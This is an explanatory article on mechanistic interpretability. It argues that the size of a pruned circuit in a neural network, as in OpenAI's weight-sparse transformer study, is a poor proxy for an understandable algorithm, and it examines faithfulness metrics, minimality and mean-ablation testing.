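# Circuit size as a proxy for interpretability: why a small pruned circuit need not be an understandable algorithm

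## What a circuit is, and what it would take to understand one

A circuit is a set of parts inside a neural network that researchers believe carries out a particular task. Circuits are a main object of study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. Nobody knows this at the outset, because engineers design the training procedure, which then sets the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on.

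One common way to find a circuit is to delete every part of the network that the task does not need. Researchers then count the remaining parts. They often take a small count as a sign that the network is interpretable, but they may still not understand how those parts perform the task.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives a text cut into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the model maintains at each token position and to which every layer adds. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the total after layer i as

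r(i) = r(i − 1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) the output of its neurons. One entry in the list is a channel. Because layers only ever add to the stream, a number that an early layer puts into a channel remains available to much later layers, unless something in between cancels it.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At every position, a head computes three short lists of numbers from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and each earlier one, converts these products into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. It then multiplies this average by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Roughly, the queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values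 determine what it copies from there.

Neurons work within a single position. Each one takes a weighted sum of channels, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and adds multiples of the result back to the stream. A block of neurons is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

The multipliers in all these sums are the weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they differ from one input to the next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for language models is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is zero if that probability is 1, and 0.69 if it is one half. This loss is called the pretraining loss when averaged over the general text used in training, and the task loss when averaged over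 examples of one narrow task.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

A circuit consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, but studies define nodes differently. Some treat a whole attention head as one node. Arora and colleagues use individual MLP neurons, and they count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that uses circuit size as its main measure of interpretability, defines a node as a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge in its models is one nonzero weight. Under these definitions, the simplest possible circuit through an MLP has three nodes (a read from one residual channel, a neuron, and a write to one residual channel) and two edges. A count of "twelve nodes" therefore means little without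 the study's definition of a node.

OpenAI's researchers built unusual models for this purpose because ordinary ones are hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or channels, so it stores them as overlapping patterns spread across many units. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things, and an observer who sees it active cannot tell which one is present. Such neurons are well documented, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that these neurons can arise without superposition, which is still unproven for large language models.

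In an ordinary, dense model, nearly all weights are nonzero and each neuron has thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues instead trained weight-sparse models by forcing nearly all weights to zero during training. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They reasoned that a concept is less likely to be spread across several neurons when each has few connections, and that a person has fewer connections to trace.

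### Closing a string

These models learned from Python code, and one of the tasks on which Gao and colleagues tested them is a useful running example. A Python string can open with either a single or a double quotation mark, but it must close with the same mark. After `print("hello` the model should predict `")`, and after `print('hello` it should predict `')`. Each prediction includes a parenthesis because the model's vocabulary has tokens that combine a quotation mark with a parenthesis. The test inputs come in pairs that differ only in the opening mark.

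A person could easily write a program to choose the quotation mark that closes a string. The program would go back to the token that opened the string, note which kind of quotation mark it contains, and output the same kind. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, describes it similarly and reports that the most interpretable models appear to contain circuits that implement exactly this procedure. Gao and colleagues' circuit for the task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

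The written procedure is useful because it also covers strings outside the examples. It implies that neither the length of the string nor the words inside it should matter. A different rule, "repeat the most recent quotation mark of either kind", gives the same answer on most strings but a different one on `print("it's late`, where the most recent mark is the apostrophe. A good score on ordinary strings therefore isn't enough to tell which rule a model follows. Anyone who claims to know the model's algorithm should be able to predict its output on the string with the apostrophe.

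### The claims inside "we found a small interpretable circuit"

Researchers test a circuit with two basic operations. Ablation overwrites a node's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as the node's average over many texts. Activation patching copies a node's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and the researcher observes how the output changes.

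Someone who says "we found a small interpretable circuit" is making at least five claims. One is that the circuit is small, which can be checked by counting nodes or edges. Another is that it is sufficient, meaning that it still does the task when everything outside it is ablated. OpenAI claims this for the quotation-mark circuit, and also claims that the circuit is necessary, meaning that the full model fails when those few connections are removed.

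A circuit is faithful if it reaches its answer in the way the full model does. A sufficient circuit may still be unfaithful, because ablation changes the network, and the surviving parts may produce the right answer by a route that the intact model does not take. Jacob Drori's replication of the OpenAI work, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), argues that this happens in weight-sparse models too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives a cleaner demonstration, using a toy network whose workings are known in advance. It examines a popular tool that replaces a model's MLPs with a substitute that is easier to read. The substitute could turn a computation of several steps in sequence into a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its output still matched the network's behaviour, but the explanation left out the intermediate steps.

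Researchers who present a circuit also claim, usually implicitly, that it is the only good candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small counterexample. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If B is set to zero, A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and if A is set to zero, B does. Each node is therefore a sufficient circuit, and both are the same size, so neither the score nor the size gives any reason to prefer one. Neither is necessary, since the full network still works when only one of them is removed. Neither is complete, because a complete circuit includes every part the full model uses for the task, including backups, and A and B are each only half of the mechanism.

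Calling a circuit "interpretable" implies that someone knows what its parts mean. For the quotation-mark circuit, that person would have to say which node distinguishes single from double quotes, which one locates the opening mark, and how the two combine. Their explanation is a human-understandable algorithm if it covers what each part computes and can be used to predict the model's behaviour correctly on new inputs.

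None of these properties follows from a circuit's size, and a circuit can have some without the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, notes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand. A sufficient circuit can also be large. The final circuit in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) has 189 attention heads, and the paper acknowledges that it does not meet the usual requirement that a circuit be minimal.

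### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Many papers call a sufficiency score "faithfulness", which makes these claims harder to separate. This usage goes back to an influential 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, which used faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for a circuit. It examined how the small language model GPT-2 picks the right name to end a sentence that mentions two people. The study scored faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name survived. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the original result as 87%.

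Arora and colleagues state the modern version as a formula. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the right answer over a wrong one, for example "are" over "is" after "The parents". Then

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)]

with each m averaged over a set of examples. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone restores the full model's average margin, and 0 means that it does no better than a network with every node ablated. The formula contains nothing about how either of them arrives at the margin. It does not even stop at 1: *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit, whose margin far exceeded that of the model it was supposed to describe.

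Other papers define faithfulness differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency by the circuit's accuracy, and faithfulness by the distance between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful when it is both necessary and sufficient. Both definitions are stricter than sufficiency alone, but they still judge the circuit by its outputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement between the two outputs on a single input is very little evidence that the underlying algorithms are alike. Gao and colleagues use the word in two senses. They write that mean ablation, which freezes the deleted nodes at their average activations, verifies that their circuits "faithfully implement" the model's computations, but in their list of limitations they call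 the same test an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

The confusion matters in practice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) took circuits with a known mechanism, edited them to produce rivals of equal size, and compared the scores. Some rivals scored higher on faithfulness than the known mechanism even though they reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour on fresh inputs. It is therefore safer to call a circuit "sufficient" when the evidence is that it does the task with the rest of the network ablated, and to reserve "faithful" for a circuit that works the way the full model does. By that usage, Arora and colleagues' formula and Wang and colleagues' 87% figure both measure sufficiency.

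### Why researchers count anyway

Gao and colleagues report small circuits across their tasks, but they write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability" and then interpret three circuits by hand. They later concede that compact circuits for particular tasks do not fully capture what people ordinarily mean by interpretability.

The case for using circuit size as a proxy is that an interpretable model should be easy to untangle, so its individual behaviours should have compact, self-contained circuits. That is plausible, but it only supports the claim that interpretable models have small circuits. Using size as a measure of interpretability requires the converse, that models with small circuits are interpretable, which the argument does not show.

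Circuit size is convenient to measure. The OpenAI team needed roughly a researcher-day to interpret one circuit by hand, even though they had chosen tasks whose circuits looked simple. Pruning, the automated search for the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen task loss, needs no human judgement about what any node means. A program can run it on all 20 of their tasks, for dense and sparse models of many sizes, and return a circuit size to plot against pretraining loss. No comparable procedure exists for asking people whether they understand a circuit. Human studies are expensive, as Barez and colleagues observe, and an explanation that is clear to an interpretability specialist may be opaque to someone else.

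Automated searches now also aim for small circuits. *MechRL* (2026) trains software agents to find circuits and, at equal faithfulness scores, rates a circuit as better if it has fewer edges or took less computation to find. It also checks whether ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, whether a random circuit of the same size would do as well, and whether the circuit contains the components that earlier human analysis identified. These checks are sensible, but a circuit can pass all of them without anyone explaining what it computes.

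## How the size of a pruned circuit is measured

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges partly because of how Gao and colleagues found and measured it. They trained a model with very few connections, searched it for the nodes needed for the task, removed some leftover nodes by hand, and counted the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes as edges. A different choice at any of these steps could have changed the count without changing how well anyone understood the model.

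### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues based their models on the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and all were trained on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models. Training is standard except that, after each update, the program keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. That fraction starts at 1 and typically falls over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

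A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the weights, still computes an update for every weight. The weight returns if its update is large enough to put it among the largest in its matrix. The researchers also kept at least four nonzero weights for every neuron and attention channel, to reduce the number of neurons that stop responding to anything. The constraint on activations is milder, allowing about 1 in 4 to be nonzero at each type of node.

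With this method, researchers can widen a model by adding neurons and channels while keeping the same number of nonzero weights, so each neuron has fewer connections. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability, partly because graphics processors are fastest on solid blocks of numbers and the nonzero weights are scattered.

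One component stays dense: a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs. Pruning leaves this table unchanged, and no node in the circuit represents it. This is harmless in the quotation-mark task, because the two inputs in a pair end in the same token and therefore receive the same adjustments. However, even a "complete" circuit diagram omits a component that contributes to every prediction.

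### Searching for the nodes a task needs

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, the model must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string. In another, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested.

For each task, the search gives every potential node i a number τ(i) between −1 and 1. A step function s turns this number into a switch, which is 1 (on) if τ(i) is positive and 0 (off) otherwise. A node that is on computes as usual, and a node that is off stays frozen at its average activation over the pretraining text. The same switch setting applies at every token position and in every example. The search then looks for the settings that minimise

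L(τ) = task loss + c × Σ s(τ(i))

where the sum is simply the number of nodes kept. The coefficient c sets the price of a node. It starts at 0.0001, and at that price a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001.

Gradient descent cannot minimise this directly. It uses how the loss changes when a parameter moves slightly, but a slight change in τ(i) almost never flips a switch, so the slope is almost always zero. Gao and colleagues therefore use a surrogate gradient. They run the model with hard on/off switches but compute the slopes as if each switch were a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. These slopes are slightly wrong, but gradient descent can use them to adjust τ(i).

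The search has eight settings, including the learning rate, the steepness of the sigmoid and c. An automated tuner called CARBS adjusts them over 32 rounds of eight pruning runs, or 256 runs for each combination of model and task. The researchers report that the early rounds give poor results and the later ones much better results. The reported size of a circuit therefore depends on how much tuning was done, and it also depends on the pruning method. A simpler method, which ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the task loss and keeps the top ones, found much larger circuits at every target loss.

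The search rarely ends at exactly the intended loss, so the program then tries different numbers of nodes, halving the range each time, until it finds the number at which the task loss is 0.15. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the correct token, whereas an even guess between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69. Pruned models also tend to be badly calibrated: their confidence does not match their accuracy. The program therefore fits a scale and a shift to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Rescaling can lower the loss of a circuit that prefers the right answer too weakly, without adding a node. Gao and colleagues write that they are unsure whether this step is principled in general.

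### Counting nodes and edges

The simplest MLP circuit has three nodes and two edges, one on each side of the neuron. Suppose a larger circuit has ten reads, ten neurons and ten writes, or 30 nodes. In a dense model, every neuron connects to every read and every write, which gives 10 × (10 + 10) = 200 edges. If each neuron had only two nonzero weights to the reads and two to the writes, the circuit would still have 30 nodes but only 40 edges, a fifth as many.

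The pruning search minimises the number of nodes, but the study's main measure of interpretability is the number of edges. Gao and colleagues prune nodes because it is computationally simpler, though they write that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Two circuits with the same number of nodes incur the same penalty during the search, even if one has five times as many edges.

Only weights count as edges, so some links in a circuit add nothing to the edge count. When a later layer reads a channel that an earlier neuron wrote to, no weight lies between the write and the read. Multiplying a query by a key uses no weight either. This is how the quotation-mark circuit can have fewer edges than nodes. The query channel and its matching key channel count as two nodes although they usually work as a pair, and the researchers say that in retrospect they should have given the two a single switch.

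Gao and colleagues summarise the 20 tasks with the geometric mean of the edge counts, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. For two circuits with 9 and 900 edges, the geometric mean is 90, whereas the ordinary average is 454.5. Shrinking a circuit from 10 edges to 5 lowers the geometric mean by the same factor as shrinking one from 1,000 to 500, although the second change would save a person far more work.

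### The sixteen-fold difference

Gao and colleagues compared a weight-sparse model with a dense model of similar pretraining loss, pruning both to a range of target losses. At any target, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Lower targets required more edges, so an edge count means little without the target loss. Drori reproduced the main results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Gao and colleagues' abstract made the same claims when they presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) cites the conference version and still gives the factor as about 16.

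Comparing circuit sizes at equal pretraining loss is important because sparsity makes a model worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues found that setting more weights to zero, while holding the total number constant, shrank the circuits but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits and lowered the loss. They could not continue this indefinitely, and preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

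Part of the sixteen-fold difference follows from how the researchers built the model, since a model with few weights has few to count. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post from the same project, says that weight sparsity "naturally implies circuit sparsity" if one treats the neurons and residual channels as the model's features. The result is still informative, because a person tracing the circuit has fewer connections to follow, and a sparse model might have needed so many extra nodes that it lost this advantage. But the factor of 16 compares only edges, so it doesn't show how many fewer parts a person would have to interpret.

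### Fewer weights, more nodes

Zhang's study shows that the two counts can move in opposite directions. Zhang worked with vision transformers, which classify images, and removed weights after training instead of training with sparse weights. The main model was DeiT-III, with 70% or 90% of its weights removed before it was retrained to recover some of its accuracy. For each of 100 image classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to the class. The search learns one switch per node, as in Gao and colleagues' method, but it aims to match the model's decisions instead of the correct labels, so it does not reward a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes.

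The same search settings can give a more accurate circuit in one model than in another, and a less accurate circuit can be smaller. To make the sizes comparable, Zhang found the lowest level of agreement that any model's circuit reached for each class, and trimmed the other circuits to that level. Zhang also prevented the network's normalisation step from amplifying the surviving nodes, because this amplification would make the pruned models' circuits look smaller.

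In the dense model, a class circuit contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes on average, or about 11,000. Circuits in the four models that Zhang pruned with Wanda, the main method, were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, but they contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%.

In Zhang's figures for the retrained models, the dense circuits used 22.8% of the model's weights. The circuits in the 70%-pruned model used 24.2% of the surviving weights, which is about 7.3% of the original number. In the 90%-pruned model, they used 24.9% of the surviving weights, or 2.5% of the original number. Dividing 22.8 by 7.3 and by 2.5 gives the reductions of 3 and 9. Pruning had removed weights throughout the model, and the circuits used about the same share of the remaining weights as before. Zhang counts nodes, as the units a reader must interpret, and concludes that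 pruning had not made the decisions much simpler, although a count of weights alone would suggest that it had.

Retraining accounts for a little of the increase in nodes. A dense model that Zhang retrained without pruning had circuits 0.24 points larger than the original model's, and one of the 70%-pruned models had circuits another 0.58 points larger. A cruder pruning method, which removes the smallest weights without using any data, enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points.

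These results do not contradict the sixteen-fold difference. Zhang suggests that a model trained with few weights can organise its computation around them, while pruning removes weights from a computation learned in a dense network. Zhang has not tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. The study does undermine the use of a weight count alone as evidence of simpler decisions.

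### The same computation in different units

A circuit's size also depends on what the researcher counts as a unit. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix W of an ordinary pretrained model as a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each intermediate coordinate between A and B becomes a unit that reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the top ones, and report both the number of selected units and the number of nonzero weights attached to them.

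In one control, Yan and colleagues isolated the effect of the units by rewriting one matrix of GPT-2 as an exact product of two dense matrices, which is possible for any matrix. They did this in two ways, neither of which changes the model's function. Both versions needed more edges than the sparse one to retain the same performance on a task, because every selected unit was connected to nearly all inputs and outputs. A circuit's edge count therefore depends partly on how the researcher chooses to describe the model.

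Yan and colleagues count every read and write weight of a selected unit, even if the other end is outside the circuit, while Gao and colleagues count only the weights that the circuit uses. In the quotation-mark circuit, the two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Yan and colleagues' rule would give a count closer to 41 for the same mechanism.

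The method can produce small circuits with much less training text than sparse training needs. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model that they trained with sparse weights from scratch. Both models had about 26.8 million nonzero weights. After some fine-tuning, the converted model reached a language-modelling loss of 3.44 using 20.6 million tokens of text, while the sparsely trained model reached 3.45 using 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the circuits were broadly similar in size. On the other two, ablating the circuits from the sparsely trained model hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, which suggests that those circuits were poor. However, the comparison is a weak test of OpenAI's approach, because only about 68% of the weights were zero and the sparsely trained model had no constraint on its activations.

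More elaborate units do not always give smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Many researchers train these autoencoders because they expect circuits made of ordinary neurons to be large.

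### How much depends on the search

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, directly measures how much the search affects circuit size. Each attention head and each MLP is a single component, and an edge runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 has 2,041 such edges. Senthil Kumar ranked each model's edges in different ways and kept as few as possible while holding task accuracy within five percentage points of the full model's, repeating this for four tasks on eight models. With the same models, tasks and definition of an edge, a random ranking produced circuits about 13 times larger than the best published ranking method did.

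The order of the training examples can also affect the measured size. In 20 of the image classes, Zhang found that the circuits of one 90%-pruned model were larger than the dense model's by 1.46 percentage points when the search processed the images in shuffled order, and by 6.1 points when it processed all images of the class first.

Senthil Kumar's main proposal is to change the model so that it has a smaller circuit to find. The procedure, which he calls condensation, repeats four steps:

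1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the task.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train a small add-on to the weights, called an adapter, so that the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
4. Accept the cut if task accuracy and general language ability both stay within 5% limits, and otherwise undo it and try a smaller one.

The condensed circuits were smaller than those from the best ranking method in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. When Senthil Kumar ran the same loop without training the adapter, the circuits were 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights. The reduction varied widely by task, averaging about 18-fold for repeating a sequence seen earlier in the text but only 2.7-fold for completing the documentation of a Python function. An average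 over tasks therefore depends on which tasks a researcher includes, and this is also true of an average over Gao and colleagues' 20 handmade tasks.

A condensed circuit describes the retrained model, which differs slightly from the original. The circuit gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and retraining raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss, so lower is better) on unfamiliar text by a median of 9%. The edge count also excludes computation inside components and in the adapter. Some condensed circuits have only three edges, but each edge carries a list of numbers and may lead into an MLP with thousands of neurons. Three edges would describe a far simpler object in OpenAI's models, where each edge is a single weight.

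### What "smallest" means

Researchers often call a pruned circuit minimal, but the word has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four, each relative to a test that the circuit must pass, such as keeping its loss below a given threshold.

They illustrate the definitions with a toy network that has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. Six nodes compute the following values:

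- v1 = y
- v2 = x
- v3 = x
- v4 = x XOR y
- v5 = x XOR y
- v6 = y XOR y, which is always 0

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any value XORed with itself gives 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the output is y. A circuit passes the test if the XOR of its own nodes equals y for every input.

| Notion | Requirement, for a circuit that passes | Example | Nodes |
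|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node makes it fail | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node makes it fail | v1, v2, v3 | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes makes it fail | v2, v4 | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit anywhere in the network passes with fewer nodes | v1 | 1 |

A search that removes one node at a time can stop too early, as it would at the circuit of v1, v2 and v3. Without v1 the output is always 0, and without v2 or v3 one copy of x remains and corrupts the answer. The search would therefore stop at three nodes, even though removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is correct on its own. The circuit of v2 and v4 computes x XOR (x XOR y) = y, but neither node works alone, so even deleting several nodes at once would not lead from it to the one-node solution.

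Stronger guarantees of minimality generally require more tests. Hadad and colleagues show that a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. A greedy search that keeps trying to remove single nodes until every removal fails finds a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the network's size. If the test is monotonic, meaning that adding nodes to a passing circuit never makes it fail, a single greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. The toy network violates this condition, since v1 passes alone but fails when v2 is added. The obvious way to guarantee a cardinally minimal circuit is to check every possible circuit, which is infeasible for all but tiny networks. For monotonic tests, Hadad and colleagues found a shortcut that sometimes reaches the true minimum,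 and they demonstrated it on small image classifiers.

A stricter test can also produce a larger circuit. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons when they compared circuit and model only on sampled inputs. When they required a proof that the two stay close for every input in a small neighbourhood, the average rose to 15.8. Only 19% of the circuits found by sampling met the stricter condition.

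Gao and colleagues' search has no such guarantee. It often kept nodes with a negligible effect on the task loss, which the researchers then removed by hand. The automated edge counts behind the factor of 16 are therefore upper bounds on the size of the smallest circuit in each model, and the search may overestimate that size by different proportions in dense and sparse models.

Senthil Kumar checked some circuits exhaustively, which was possible because they were so small. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can test one by one, while a circuit with 400 edges has 2^400. Of 19 condensed circuits with at most 13 edges, 11 had no smaller subset that preserved task accuracy. In the worst of the others, the procedure had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough. In Hadad and colleagues' terms, the 11 are subset-minimal. They may still not be the smallest possible, because the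 check covered only the edges already in each circuit, and a different set of edges elsewhere in the model might preserve accuracy with fewer. Senthil Kumar defends size as a practical proxy for interpretability because it determines which checks can be run. The smallest of the corresponding circuits from the unmodified models had 68 edges, too many to test exhaustively.

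## Mean ablation: testing whether a circuit is enough

A circuit's size means little unless we know what test the circuit had to pass. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, which replaces a deleted node's value with its mean. The choice of replacement value affects which circuits pass, and therefore how small a circuit can be.

### What replaces a deleted node

Nobody can simply take a node out of a network, because later nodes still need a number from it. In mean ablation, that number is the node's average over a reference dataset of N texts:

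mean(i) = [a(i, x1) + a(i, x2) + … + a(i, xN)] / N

Here a(i, x) is the activation of node i on text x. An ablated node outputs mean(i) for every text, so it carries no information about the current one. Zero ablation uses 0 instead of mean(i), and resample ablation uses a(i, x′), the node's activation on another, randomly chosen text x′.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model closes strings using two nodes. Node A is 1 if the string opened with a double quotation mark and −1 if it opened with a single one. Node B has nothing to do with quotation marks. It is equally often 1, 3, 7 or 9, so its mean is 5. The margin by which the model favours the double mark is

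m = 3A + B − 5

where the constant −5 offsets B's average. A researcher proposes that A alone is the circuit, and ablates B. For each case, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and the table gives the average over double-quoted and single-quoted strings.

| What replaces B | Margin for the correct mark | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full model) | −1, 1, 5 or 7 | 75% | 0.41 |
| Zero | −2 or 8 | 50% | 1.06 |
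| Its mean, 5 | 3 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Its value on another text | −1, 1, 5 or 7 | 75% | 0.41 |

With zero ablation, the model always chooses the single mark, because the −5 no longer has anything to offset. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later nodes may depend on a node's average. Something similar happens in the quotation-mark circuit, where one query channel is nearly constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed this query at a constant value on all pretraining text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much.

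Resample ablation correctly gives the same score as the full model, because B is irrelevant to the task. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of neural networks, uses resampling because it fits the claim researchers usually want to test, which is that a component's output carries no information about the current input that matters for the task. They rarely mean that the output is unused, which they could check by replacing it with an enormous number. An activation from another text keeps the component's usual range of values and breaks only the link with the current input.

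Mean ablation, by contrast, produces a circuit that outperforms the model it is supposed to describe, because fixing B at its mean removes the errors that B's variation was causing.

The information that mean ablation removes also depends on the dataset used to compute the averages. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice, and they averaged over similar sentences with three different names. Their ablated nodes therefore lose the information about which name is repeated but can still carry the information that a name should come next. Gao and colleagues average over general pretraining text, so an ablated node cannot carry the information that the model is inside a string, and the circuit has to supply it.

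### Removing everything else, then removing the circuit

In the sufficiency test, Gao and colleagues mean-ablate every node outside the circuit and measure the task loss. Pruning already selects nodes by this measure, so any circuit it returns at the target loss has already passed the test. The researchers learn only how few nodes were enough.

For the necessity test, the researchers instead mean-ablate the circuit's nodes and leave the rest of the network intact. The task loss rises sharply, even though these nodes are a tiny fraction of the model. This evidence is more independent because the search never tried to maximise the damage from removing a circuit. The result also makes it unlikely that the full model has a completely separate mechanism that can do the task alone.

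However, a circuit can pass the necessity test without including everything the model uses. If a computation runs through a chain of nodes, removing any one of them breaks it. Gao and colleagues removed circuits of various sizes and found that removing the larger, more accurate ones did only slightly more damage. A smaller circuit must lack something that helps the larger one reach a lower loss, yet removing the smaller circuit harms the model almost as much, so the test is not very sensitive to missing parts.

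### Three objections to mean ablation

Redwood Research raises three objections to zero and mean ablation, and Gao and colleagues answer each of them.

One objection is that ablation can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. A node's mean may be a value the node never takes. In the invented example, A is always 1 or −1 but averages 0. Later nodes then receive combinations of inputs they were not trained on, and their outputs may be poor evidence of how the intact model works.

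Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes. Even then, they argue, unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. The first claim doesn't account for the way their models rescale the residual stream before each layer according to its overall size. Because of this rescaling, freezing channels that the circuit never reads can amplify or shrink the ones it does read. Zhang had to block a similar effect in vision transformers to make circuit sizes comparable. The second claim is plausible for a circuit chosen at random, but pruning compares many circuits and keeps the ones with the lowest loss, so it will tend to find the rare cases where an unusual activation helps.

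Redwood Research also objects that mean ablation can change measured performance unpredictably. For example, a frozen node might push the output towards the double quotation mark, so that ablating it appears to help on double-quoted strings and hurt on single-quoted ones. Gao and colleagues' method protects against this particular problem because their examples come in pairs with opposite answers, and the shift they fit to the logits can cancel a constant push in one direction.

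They reply more generally that they expect unpredictable effects to add noise and make models look less interpretable on average, and that these effects are unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. The invented example shows that this can happen, though. Freezing B reduces the loss from 0.41 to 0.05, so node A alone meets a target of 0.15 that the full model misses. Neither the pairing nor the shift prevents this. The sixteen-fold difference between the circuits of dense and sparse models remains if such effects shrink both by the same factor, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

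The remaining objection is that mean ablation removes variation the model may need. Gao and colleagues answer with the necessity test, arguing that removing the circuit's nodes would not destroy performance if those nodes were not the ones that mattered. They say this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

A second invented example shows what the necessity test can miss. Suppose node P locates the opening quotation mark and node Q supplies its type, as 1 or −1. A backup node, R, can also supply the type, but it outputs 0 unless Q does, which never happens in the intact model. Q averages 0 over the reference texts, so mean-ablating Q switches R on. A search could therefore return P and R as the circuit. They pass the sufficiency test, and also the necessity test, because the model cannot close the string without P. But the intact model doesn't use R. It gets the type from Q, which the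 circuit omits.

Resample ablation would reveal the mistake. Q would take its value, 1 or −1, from another text, R would stay at zero, and the model would predict the correct mark only about half the time.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that resample ablation is the stricter test and report that, in early experiments, it was much harder for their circuits to pass. They still consider the loss of faithfulness from using means "not so bad". The test may have been harder because the ablated nodes carry information needed for the task, in which case the circuits are missing something, or because thousands of activations that no longer match the current text simply add noise. The early result alone does not show which explanation is right.

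### Backup heads

Even a circuit made only of nodes that the intact model uses may be incomplete. If a model has two paths that do the same job, as in the example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a search for the smallest circuit will keep one and drop the other, because adding the second path barely lowers the loss.

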